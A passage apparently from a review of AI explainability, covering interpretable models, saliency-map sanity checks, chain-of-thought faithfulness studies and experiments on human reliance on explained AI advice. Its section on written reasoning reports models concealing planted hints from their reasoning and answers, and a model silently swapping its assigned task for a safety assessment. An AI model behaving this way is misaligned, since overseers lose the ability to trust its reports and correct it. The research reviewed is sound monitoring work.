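where λ is the price of complexity. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Older methods add conditions one at a time and never look for the best overall set. According to Rudin, they might end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate, and nobody can follow 200 conditions. Finding the best short list is computationally hard, though on the Florida data it took less than a minute.

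### Estimating what an opaque model used

A large neural network has no short list of terms that a person could read to explain an output. Feature attribution methods instead estimate how much each input contributed to the output. The best-known ones, LIME and SHAP, work with any kind of model because they only need to run it.

LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to these results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and reports the simple model's terms. For the loan, it would vary the income, the amount and the university and record how the probability changed. The result applies only to cases similar to this applicant's, and it depends on how the method measures similarity.

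SHAP divides the difference between an average prediction and the actual prediction among the inputs. It uses Shapley values from game theory, which are calculated by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes. A simplified version for the loan starts from the intercept alone, which gives a probability of 55%. Adding the university lowers this by 17 to 20 percentage points, depending on which inputs are already included, and by 18.8 on average. Income adds an average of 20.5 points and loan size removes 14.1, which brings the probability to 43%. SHAP itself starts from the average prediction for a reference group of applicants, so its figures depend on the group chosen.

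Attributions to single inputs can miss how inputs work together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model for which a name matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence. Highlighting the name doesn't show that the model relied on the match.

A simple model fitted to an opaque one can also reproduce its outputs while using different inputs, so matching outputs are weak evidence that the simple model explains the opaque one faithfully. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only because race correlates with age and criminal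 history. She suggests calling such fitted models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### Heat maps, similar cases and counterfactuals

For an image, software can display the estimated importance of each pixel as a heat map (or saliency map) laid over the picture. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label, such as "husky", would change if a pixel changed slightly. A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not how the network used them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Researchers who demonstrate a method only on the correct label will not see this problem.

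Another kind of explanation shows similar cases. The bank could show the applicant three earlier applicants who resembled her and what happened to them. If a separate search picks out these people, it may use a measure of similarity that has nothing to do with the model's. Rudin and her collaborators avoided this with a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to choose the species, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it used. The comparisons still don't show why the network rates two patches of feathers as alike.

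A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. If the loan in the example was €30,000 and its term is proportional to the amount, the bank would have approved anything under €15,000. Anyone with access to the model can verify this by running it again, which makes a counterfactual the easiest explanation to check. But a decision can have several counterfactuals, and here a higher income or a different university would also have reversed it. An applicant told only about the loan size gets true and useful information but learns nothing about the university. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs between people, since paying off $1,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and very hard for another.

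### Do heat maps depend on what the network learned?

A heat map that highlights the bird in a picture looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output end back to the input, and recomputed the heat maps after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained its behaviour should have changed completely. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so its heat maps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

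The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. A method combining guided backpropagation and GradCAM also failed.

The experimenters also tested two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input. Randomising the weights scrambled the plus and minus signs in their maps almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues traced the outline to the input. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. They also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained model. A person looking at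 such a map may see the outline of a tumour and assume that the network relied on it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results by showing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects and the network was trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed the test. The images probably matter because a picture with a single object gives any method little else to highlight. Failing the 2018 test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. A method that passes may still be unfaithful, because its maps can change with the network and still misdescribe it.

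Still, feature-importance methods have a poor record overall. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists repeated failures, with results that varied by task and model, and cites theoretical work suggesting that importance scores computed after the fact may never be reliably faithful. Some researchers instead design the network to produce the explanation map itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier of this kind, whose maps did change greatly when the experimenters randomised its weights.

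The difference matters when a network has learned the wrong thing. Rudin describes a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which indicates the type of X-ray machine. She writes that even an explanation method would have exposed this. But *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites 2022 work by Adebayo and others in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model relied on a misleading correlation. An engineer who already suspects the word "portable" can check the map for it, but a map that shows no such problem is weak evidence that none exists. Explanation methods can also be made to conceal what a model uses.

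### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out its reasons either after giving an answer or before it. When the reasons come first, as a series of steps leading to the answer, they are called a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

Such text is dangerous because it is easy to read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A language model that refused the loan might write that the amount was high relative to the applicant's income. This sounds reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the applicant's university was the deciding factor.

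A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than reasons written afterwards, because the model has the chain as input when it produces its answer. But in 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short chains of thought from Claude models of the time, or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

Most tests of written reasoning use a planted hint. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The best-known measurements are from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Further training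 that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The five types of hint that consisted of added text changed the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the trials. Young assessed the reasoning in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. The other used a program to search for telltale words such as "professor" and a panel of three other language models to classify unclear cases.

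| The hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
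| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation. The models' reasoning was least likely to acknowledge hints that apply social pressure by citing a professor or the model's own supposed earlier answer. Chatbot users often apply this kind of pressure by mentioning what they already think.

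The two columns of percentages differ most for the professor hint. If a chain of thought mentions the professor and then derives the answer by a seemingly independent argument, the word search counts it as acknowledging the hint, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Because the result depends on what counts as an acknowledgement, a single percentage for a model's faithfulness means little without the scoring rule.

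For the same reason, Young's higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even under the broader definition, the reasoning for about a quarter of the affected answers did not acknowledge the hint that influenced them.

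Many products show only the final answer, so users may never see the chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression. The hint may instead be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but people who read only the answer are uninformed in either case.

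*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, which are artificial and might make models explain themselves less well than they otherwise would. It looked for signs of unfaithful explanations, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

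*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which a model did not carry out the task as instructed. The chains of thought of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were mostly about the document's structure and never mentioned that the model was overriding its instructions. Claude Sonnet's chains of thought looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with a safety assessment, which a reader could notice only by knowing the original instruction. Both models' outputs were wrong in the same way, and neither model's chain of thought alone would have alerted a supervisor.

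Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that a chain of thought may still be highly informative for monitoring even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. If a model's reasoning mentions an improper hint seven times out of ten, a supervisor who reads it will catch many problems that the answer alone would not reveal. But the supervisor should give more weight to a suspicious passage than to the absence of one.

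### Should important decisions rely only on readable models?

Rudin's solution is to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make it unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

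This argument is strong against using a simple model to stand in for a complicated one for every input, but weaker against explanations that claim less. The counterfactual about the €15,000 loan is exactly true of the opaque model, and it doesn't replace that model because it covers only one applicant.

Rudin also gives practical reasons. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, many of which people type in by hand. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one. The score also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing from the score. They could see that it is missing if the formula were published. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret. Judging by its documentation, Rudin says, it would be readable if its owner released it.

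Much of the dispute is about accuracy, because there would be little reason to accept an opaque model if a readable one predicted just as well. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns such as age or income. The short rule list for rearrest was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but readable models did equally well. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another. Being able to read the results helped Rudin's team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

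She offers a general reason why this might happen often. A finite dataset usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate, and the larger and more varied this group of models is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one. The argument makes accurate, readable models plausible in many fields but doesn't guarantee that one exists in any particular field, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert work.

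Comparisons by other researchers partly support her. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 2011 comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. Opaque models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using a readable one was limited. The same review cites research on public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 sets of tabular data. For yes-or-no classification, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data did not predict which would perform best. The study did not include opaque models, so it can't show whether readable methods are as accurate, but it suggests that an organisation should try several readable methods before concluding that none is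 good enough.

Some results go against her. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that standard readable models did worse than a new kind of neural network on nearly all the datasets it tried. This result calls for caution because the paper introduced the network itself, and it presents the network as readable too.

Other critics accept that explanations of opaque models are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. Hatherley and colleagues point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these, too, often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, a doctor needs to be able to predict how the system's output would change with the patient's data, and Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations improved that ability. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*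 (2024) treats explanations of single outputs as sources of hypotheses to test. That suits an engineer with time to run the tests better than a loan officer with a queue of applicants. Whether explanations help such users make better decisions is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

The replies are strongest where no readable model performs as well. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition and that "readable" is harder to define there. Her bird classifier was about as accurate as the opaque networks it came from, but it kept most of their opaque parts and added a readable last stage. For open-ended work with language, nobody has built a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large language model. Rudin's proposals allow for such cases. One would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions only if an equally accurate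 readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives were.

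## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

An explanation benefits a supervisor if it helps them accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. In most experiments, explanations made people accept more outputs, both right and wrong. Their decisions sometimes became more accurate anyway, because most of the outputs were right. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an explanation helped people tell right outputs from wrong ones or just made them accept more outputs.

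### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time (the numbers are invented). Its users accept 70% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, they accept 560 of the 800 right outputs and reject 100 of the 200 wrong ones, so their reliance is appropriate in 66% of cases. The developer then adds explanations, and both acceptance rates rise by ten percentage points. Users now accept 640 right outputs and reject 80 wrong ones, so their reliance is appropriate in 72% of cases.

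Discernment stayed at 20 points despite this apparent success. Users accepted more outputs, including 20 more wrong ones. If they had accepted everything, they would have reached 80% accuracy with a discernment of zero.

The general formula is

appropriate reliance = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b),

where p is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that users accept, and b is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. If an explanation raises a and b by the same amount d, appropriate reliance changes by (2p − 1) × d. With p = 0.8 and d = 10 points, the gain is 6 points. With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanation changes nothing, and with one that is right 40% of the time, it costs 2 points.

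When an explanation improves accuracy merely by persuading people to follow the AI, the gain lasts only as long as the AI stays more accurate than its users, and in that case an instruction to follow the AI would work just as well and cost less. Organisations keep a person in the process mainly for the cases that the AI gets wrong, and in those cases a merely persuasive explanation does harm.

### Advice on used cars

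*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in an experiment where 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical data and a verdict from GPT-5.1, a language model made by OpenAI. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the experimenters chose the listings so that the AI was right about 75% of them.

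One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical data alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation. The table gives the results, with acceptance rates and discernment calculated from the published figures.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discernment (points) | Correct decisions |
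|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions rose by five percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while discernment rose by about one. Participants in all four groups would have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

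In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a result that just reached significance in a preregistered one-sided test. But explanations' effect on how often participants accepted advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Each participant saw only about four listings with wrong advice, so the experiment can't rule out a small improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

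Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all decisions. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have been worse, introducing three errors for every one corrected, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Participants therefore had some ability to spot wrong advice, but not enough for their overrides to reduce errors overall.

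People can easily mistake a description of the system for evidence about the case. In this experiment, the AI was by design right equally often whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed. When they agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had practically no effect. Participants apparently treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could easily share its mistakes. Disagreement may well be a sign of error in a real product, but nobody told participants which of their decisions were correct, so they could not learn whether it was one here.

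### Written reasons for right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, predates current language models and tested explanations in sentiment analysis and logical reasoning. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with AI assistance, but no better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone.

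Language models write far more fluent explanations than the systems of 2021, which could make the explanations more useful or more misleading. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers attributed to a fictitious model called Theta, half of which were right. The experimenters had prepared the answers in 2024 with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

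| Theta's answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the experimenters picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could be due to chance. Sources had a clearly different effect, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

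The participants' ratings suggest why the explanations helped so little. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta justified its answer. Answers with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different when the answer is wrong, and to these participants it did not. The experimenters had obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues say these explanations resembled what the model wrote when given only the question.

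Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to the answer about Brazil, more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the population figures in it were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. But the contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

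Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When answers came without sources, 71% of participants who saw a right answer with no explanation said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65% to 28%.

More convincing explanations do not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, predicted people's income or whether students would pass a course. The 320 participants were split into groups that saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none, but extremely persuasive explanations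 did not increase reliance further and slowed their decisions.

An exploratory analysis suggests that discernment fell. Participants with explanations accepted more predictions, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Flat accuracy is unsurprising, because the AI was right about 70% of the time, so even if both acceptance rates had risen by five points, accuracy would have improved by only two. Unlike the car buyers, these participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, but the explanations still did not make them more accurate.

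In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. Neither written reasons nor highlighting the relevant words significantly improved their accuracy. Written reasons raised over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Participants took about 6 seconds per case with the AI's verdict alone and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation.

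This study measured over-reliance in the wide sense, including mistakes that people would have made anyway. In cases the AI got wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 75% of the time when they saw the AI's written reasons and 52% of the time without any AI. The AI's advice and reasons therefore account for at most about a third of the errors tutors made with the AI. The rest probably occurred because the cases were hard for people and the AI alike.

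### Two studies of melanoma

Doctors might benefit more from explanations than the general public because they can better judge whether the reasons are sound. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that distinguished melanomas from harmless moles by detecting features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. It then named the features and outlined them on the image.

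The clinicians first diagnosed images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the plain diagnosis. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. When the system was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 67.9% of the time with explanations and 63.0% without. That difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the explanations helped them catch errors.

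In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version of the system on 76 dermatologists. This time balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
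|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 clinicians | 76 dermatologists |
| Plain AI diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Gain in points | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.013 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a true gain of one or two points would fit both. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the p-values, is about −1 to 3 points in the 2024 study and about 0.6 to 5 points in the 2025 study.

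Even this small benefit is uncertain, because the dermatologists in the 2025 study saw the explanations only after seeing the same images with the plain diagnosis. Some of the gain may come from having a second look. A fairer test would show half of the dermatologists the explanations first. The dermatologists also may not have become better at recognising the AI's mistakes, since accuracy can rise when people follow a good system more often.

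### Is the explanation worth checking?

Some researchers think explanations fail because using them properly takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues made this case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). As Chen, Liao and colleagues describe the argument in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023), people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI, and current explanations often take so much effort to verify that people defer.

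In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and each mistake the user misses adds two minutes of work later. A check that always catches mistakes saves an average of 24 seconds of that later work. A sensible user will therefore accept answers unchecked if checking takes a minute, but should check every time if an explanation cuts that to ten seconds. A longer explanation doesn't change the decision if checking still takes a minute. Higher stakes can change it. If a missed mistake adds six minutes, a check saves 72 seconds on average, so even a one-minute check is worthwhile.

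On this view, over-reliance is often a reasonable response to a bad design. If so, the same explanation should work better in a task where mistakes have serious consequences. In many experiments, mistakes have little consequence for the participants. Mishra and colleagues paid their participants a fixed sum, as did Kim and colleagues, so careful checking earned no extra money.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) makes the related argument that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. Suppose a travel app shows a passenger a train that reaches Vienna before 18:00. She can confirm this by checking the timetable for that train. But if the app reports that no train arrives before 18:00, neither a single train nor a description of how the app searched can prove it. Whether people can use an explanation to verify an answer therefore depends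 partly on the question. A radiologist can inspect a spot that software has marked, but can't check an unmarked image without reading all of it.

This argument also explains why a faithful explanation may not help. A loan officer judging a bank model's decision needs information about the applicant, or about how often the model is wrong in such cases, and the model's full calculation contains neither. Mishra and colleagues explain their own results the same way, since their participants learned how the AI had assessed a car but got no new evidence about the car. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors, because they focused on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

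The sources in the Theta experiment were real web pages with mostly accurate and relevant information, so people could use them to check Theta's answers. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who had sources but opened none. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one.

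So even a fairly easy check has a limited effect if it is optional. Sources that are invented or don't support an answer may also make it seem more credible than it should, and language models have produced both kinds. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, though the study did not test bad sources.

### Similar cases instead of lists of features

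The best results for explanations come from a small 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or what profession an online biography described. They first worked alone, then saw the same cases with an AI's prediction and one of two kinds of explanation.

For half of the cases, participants saw a list of features with LIME's estimate of how much each had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases, fewer than in normal use, because the experimenters had included extra errors.

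| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature list | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants shown similar cases were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. Feature lists made participants more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall effect was small. Similar cases also improved accuracy when the AI was right, but did not reduce it when the AI was wrong.

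The similar cases helped participants by showing them when the AI had been wrong before. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both people shown for comparison, and its current prediction was also wrong in all 23. Participants gave the correct answer in 20 of these decisions. When the AI was wrong but had been right about both comparison people, participants gave the correct answer in only 9 of 33 decisions.

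Feature lists also contained a warning sign. Sometimes the features for and against a prediction almost balanced, which suggests that the AI could easily have decided the other way. By Chen and colleagues' measure, this happened in 41 of 78 wrong predictions but only 23 of 130 right ones. Participants seldom mentioned it, though, and it made hardly any difference to what they did. They corrected 9 of the 41 wrong predictions with nearly balanced features and 7 of the other 37. Adding up bars or coloured words in one's head is harder than seeing that the AI was wrong twice.

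Participants thought aloud as they worked. Those who looked at a feature list often began to doubt their first impression, or felt they had to form an opinion about details they would otherwise have ignored. One complained that highlighted words made them "think less". Similar cases, by contrast, seemed to leave people free to consider the case in front of them first. They could also give participants new ideas about the task. One participant concluded from a similar biography that an organisation had to do with teaching, and changed the answer from psychologist to teacher.

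A small sample of the AI's record on similar cases, shown with the true answers, helped people more than the feature list, which gave the AI's reasons at least approximately. A simple nearest-neighbour search of the training data had picked the similar cases, and it could have picked the same ones for any model trained on that data. The result therefore doesn't show that people need more of the AI's reasoning.

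These results need confirmation because the experiment was small and exploratory, and thinking aloud probably made participants more attentive than users normally are. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples improved appropriate reliance less than feature lists did, though the two studies used different tasks and chose their examples differently. A hospital or bank that wants to show users similar cases also needs to know how those cases turned out, and it may not be allowed to show other people's data.

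### Why the results differ

A large part of the disagreement comes from how accurate the AI is compared with its users. When the AI is clearly more accurate, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will look helpful. The AI in the car experiment was right 75% of the time, and explanations improved accuracy there. In the income and profession tasks, the AI was right 62.5% of the time, hardly more often than participants working alone, and feature lists had little effect on accuracy. The same rates of accepting right and wrong answers can even lead to opposite recommendations, depending on the AI's accuracy. In the Theta experiment, where half the AI's answers were right, people scored 52.6% with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have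 scored 69% with sources alone and 74% with both.

Sources and similar cases improved discernment while most written reasons did not, and differences in accuracy don't explain why. Sources and similar cases gave people facts from outside the AI's argument that could contradict it. A written justification for a wrong answer rarely contains such a fact unless the justification is inconsistent, and then the reader has to notice the inconsistency. The case for explanations is therefore strongest where they point to something a user can quickly check, such as a passage in a contract or a mark on a scan.

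Expertise also affects how well people use AI advice, but it doesn't always help. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified images of skin gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely did such examinations became less accurate with them. This fits the idea that users need to know enough to evaluate an explanation. In the tutoring study, however, trained tutors made less accurate decisions with the AI than untrained people did. The tutors were better at rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice, which was four times as common.

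Explanations have improved people's decisions in some experiments. Schemmer and colleagues reported in 2023 that feature lists led people to adopt more right advice without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. In a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, visitors to an art festival made better decisions about picking mushrooms when the AI explained itself. But a developer who claims that a particular explanation works should report how often people accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones, with and without the explanation, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether both rates rose.

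## Why do users miss algorithmic bias?

A user can sometimes check an explanation against the case at hand, but algorithmic bias is a difference in a model's decisions between groups of cases. A bank employee who sees a model refuse a woman's loan application can ask whether the reasons are sound. To find out whether the model refuses women too often, the employee has to compare its decisions on many women and many men, and may never see enough cases from either group.

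### How many cases it takes to see a gap

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave people a lending model that approved 60% of men and 40% of women. To detect such a gap, an investigator needs approximately this many cases from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Rates of 60% and 40% require about 95 men and 95 women, and smaller gaps require many more.

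| Approval rates | Lower rate divided by higher rate | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.67 | 95 |
| 60% and 48% | 0.80 | 267 |
| 60% and 50% | 0.83 | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 0.92 | about 1,530 |

An employee who handles ten applications a week, half of them from women, would need 19 weeks to collect enough cases to detect the largest gap in the table and nearly six years for the smallest. She would also have to keep a tally. If only one applicant in ten were a woman, she would need about 530 applications to detect even the largest gap.

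Ten decisions provide almost no evidence of whether a model is biased. In a batch of five men and five women, a model that approves 60% of men and 40% of women will approve more men than women 63% of the time. A model that approves half of all applicants regardless of sex will do so 38% of the time. The participants in Goyal and colleagues' experiment saw ten applicants per round, and the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women, so participants who saw nothing suspicious in those decisions interpreted them correctly.

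### Which gap counts as bias?

Demographic parity means that a system accepts the same share of each group. Goyal and colleagues measured it for loans by dividing the women's approval rate by the men's, so 1 means equal rates. Their model scored 0.67. They applied the four-fifths rule from the 1978 American guidelines on hiring, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

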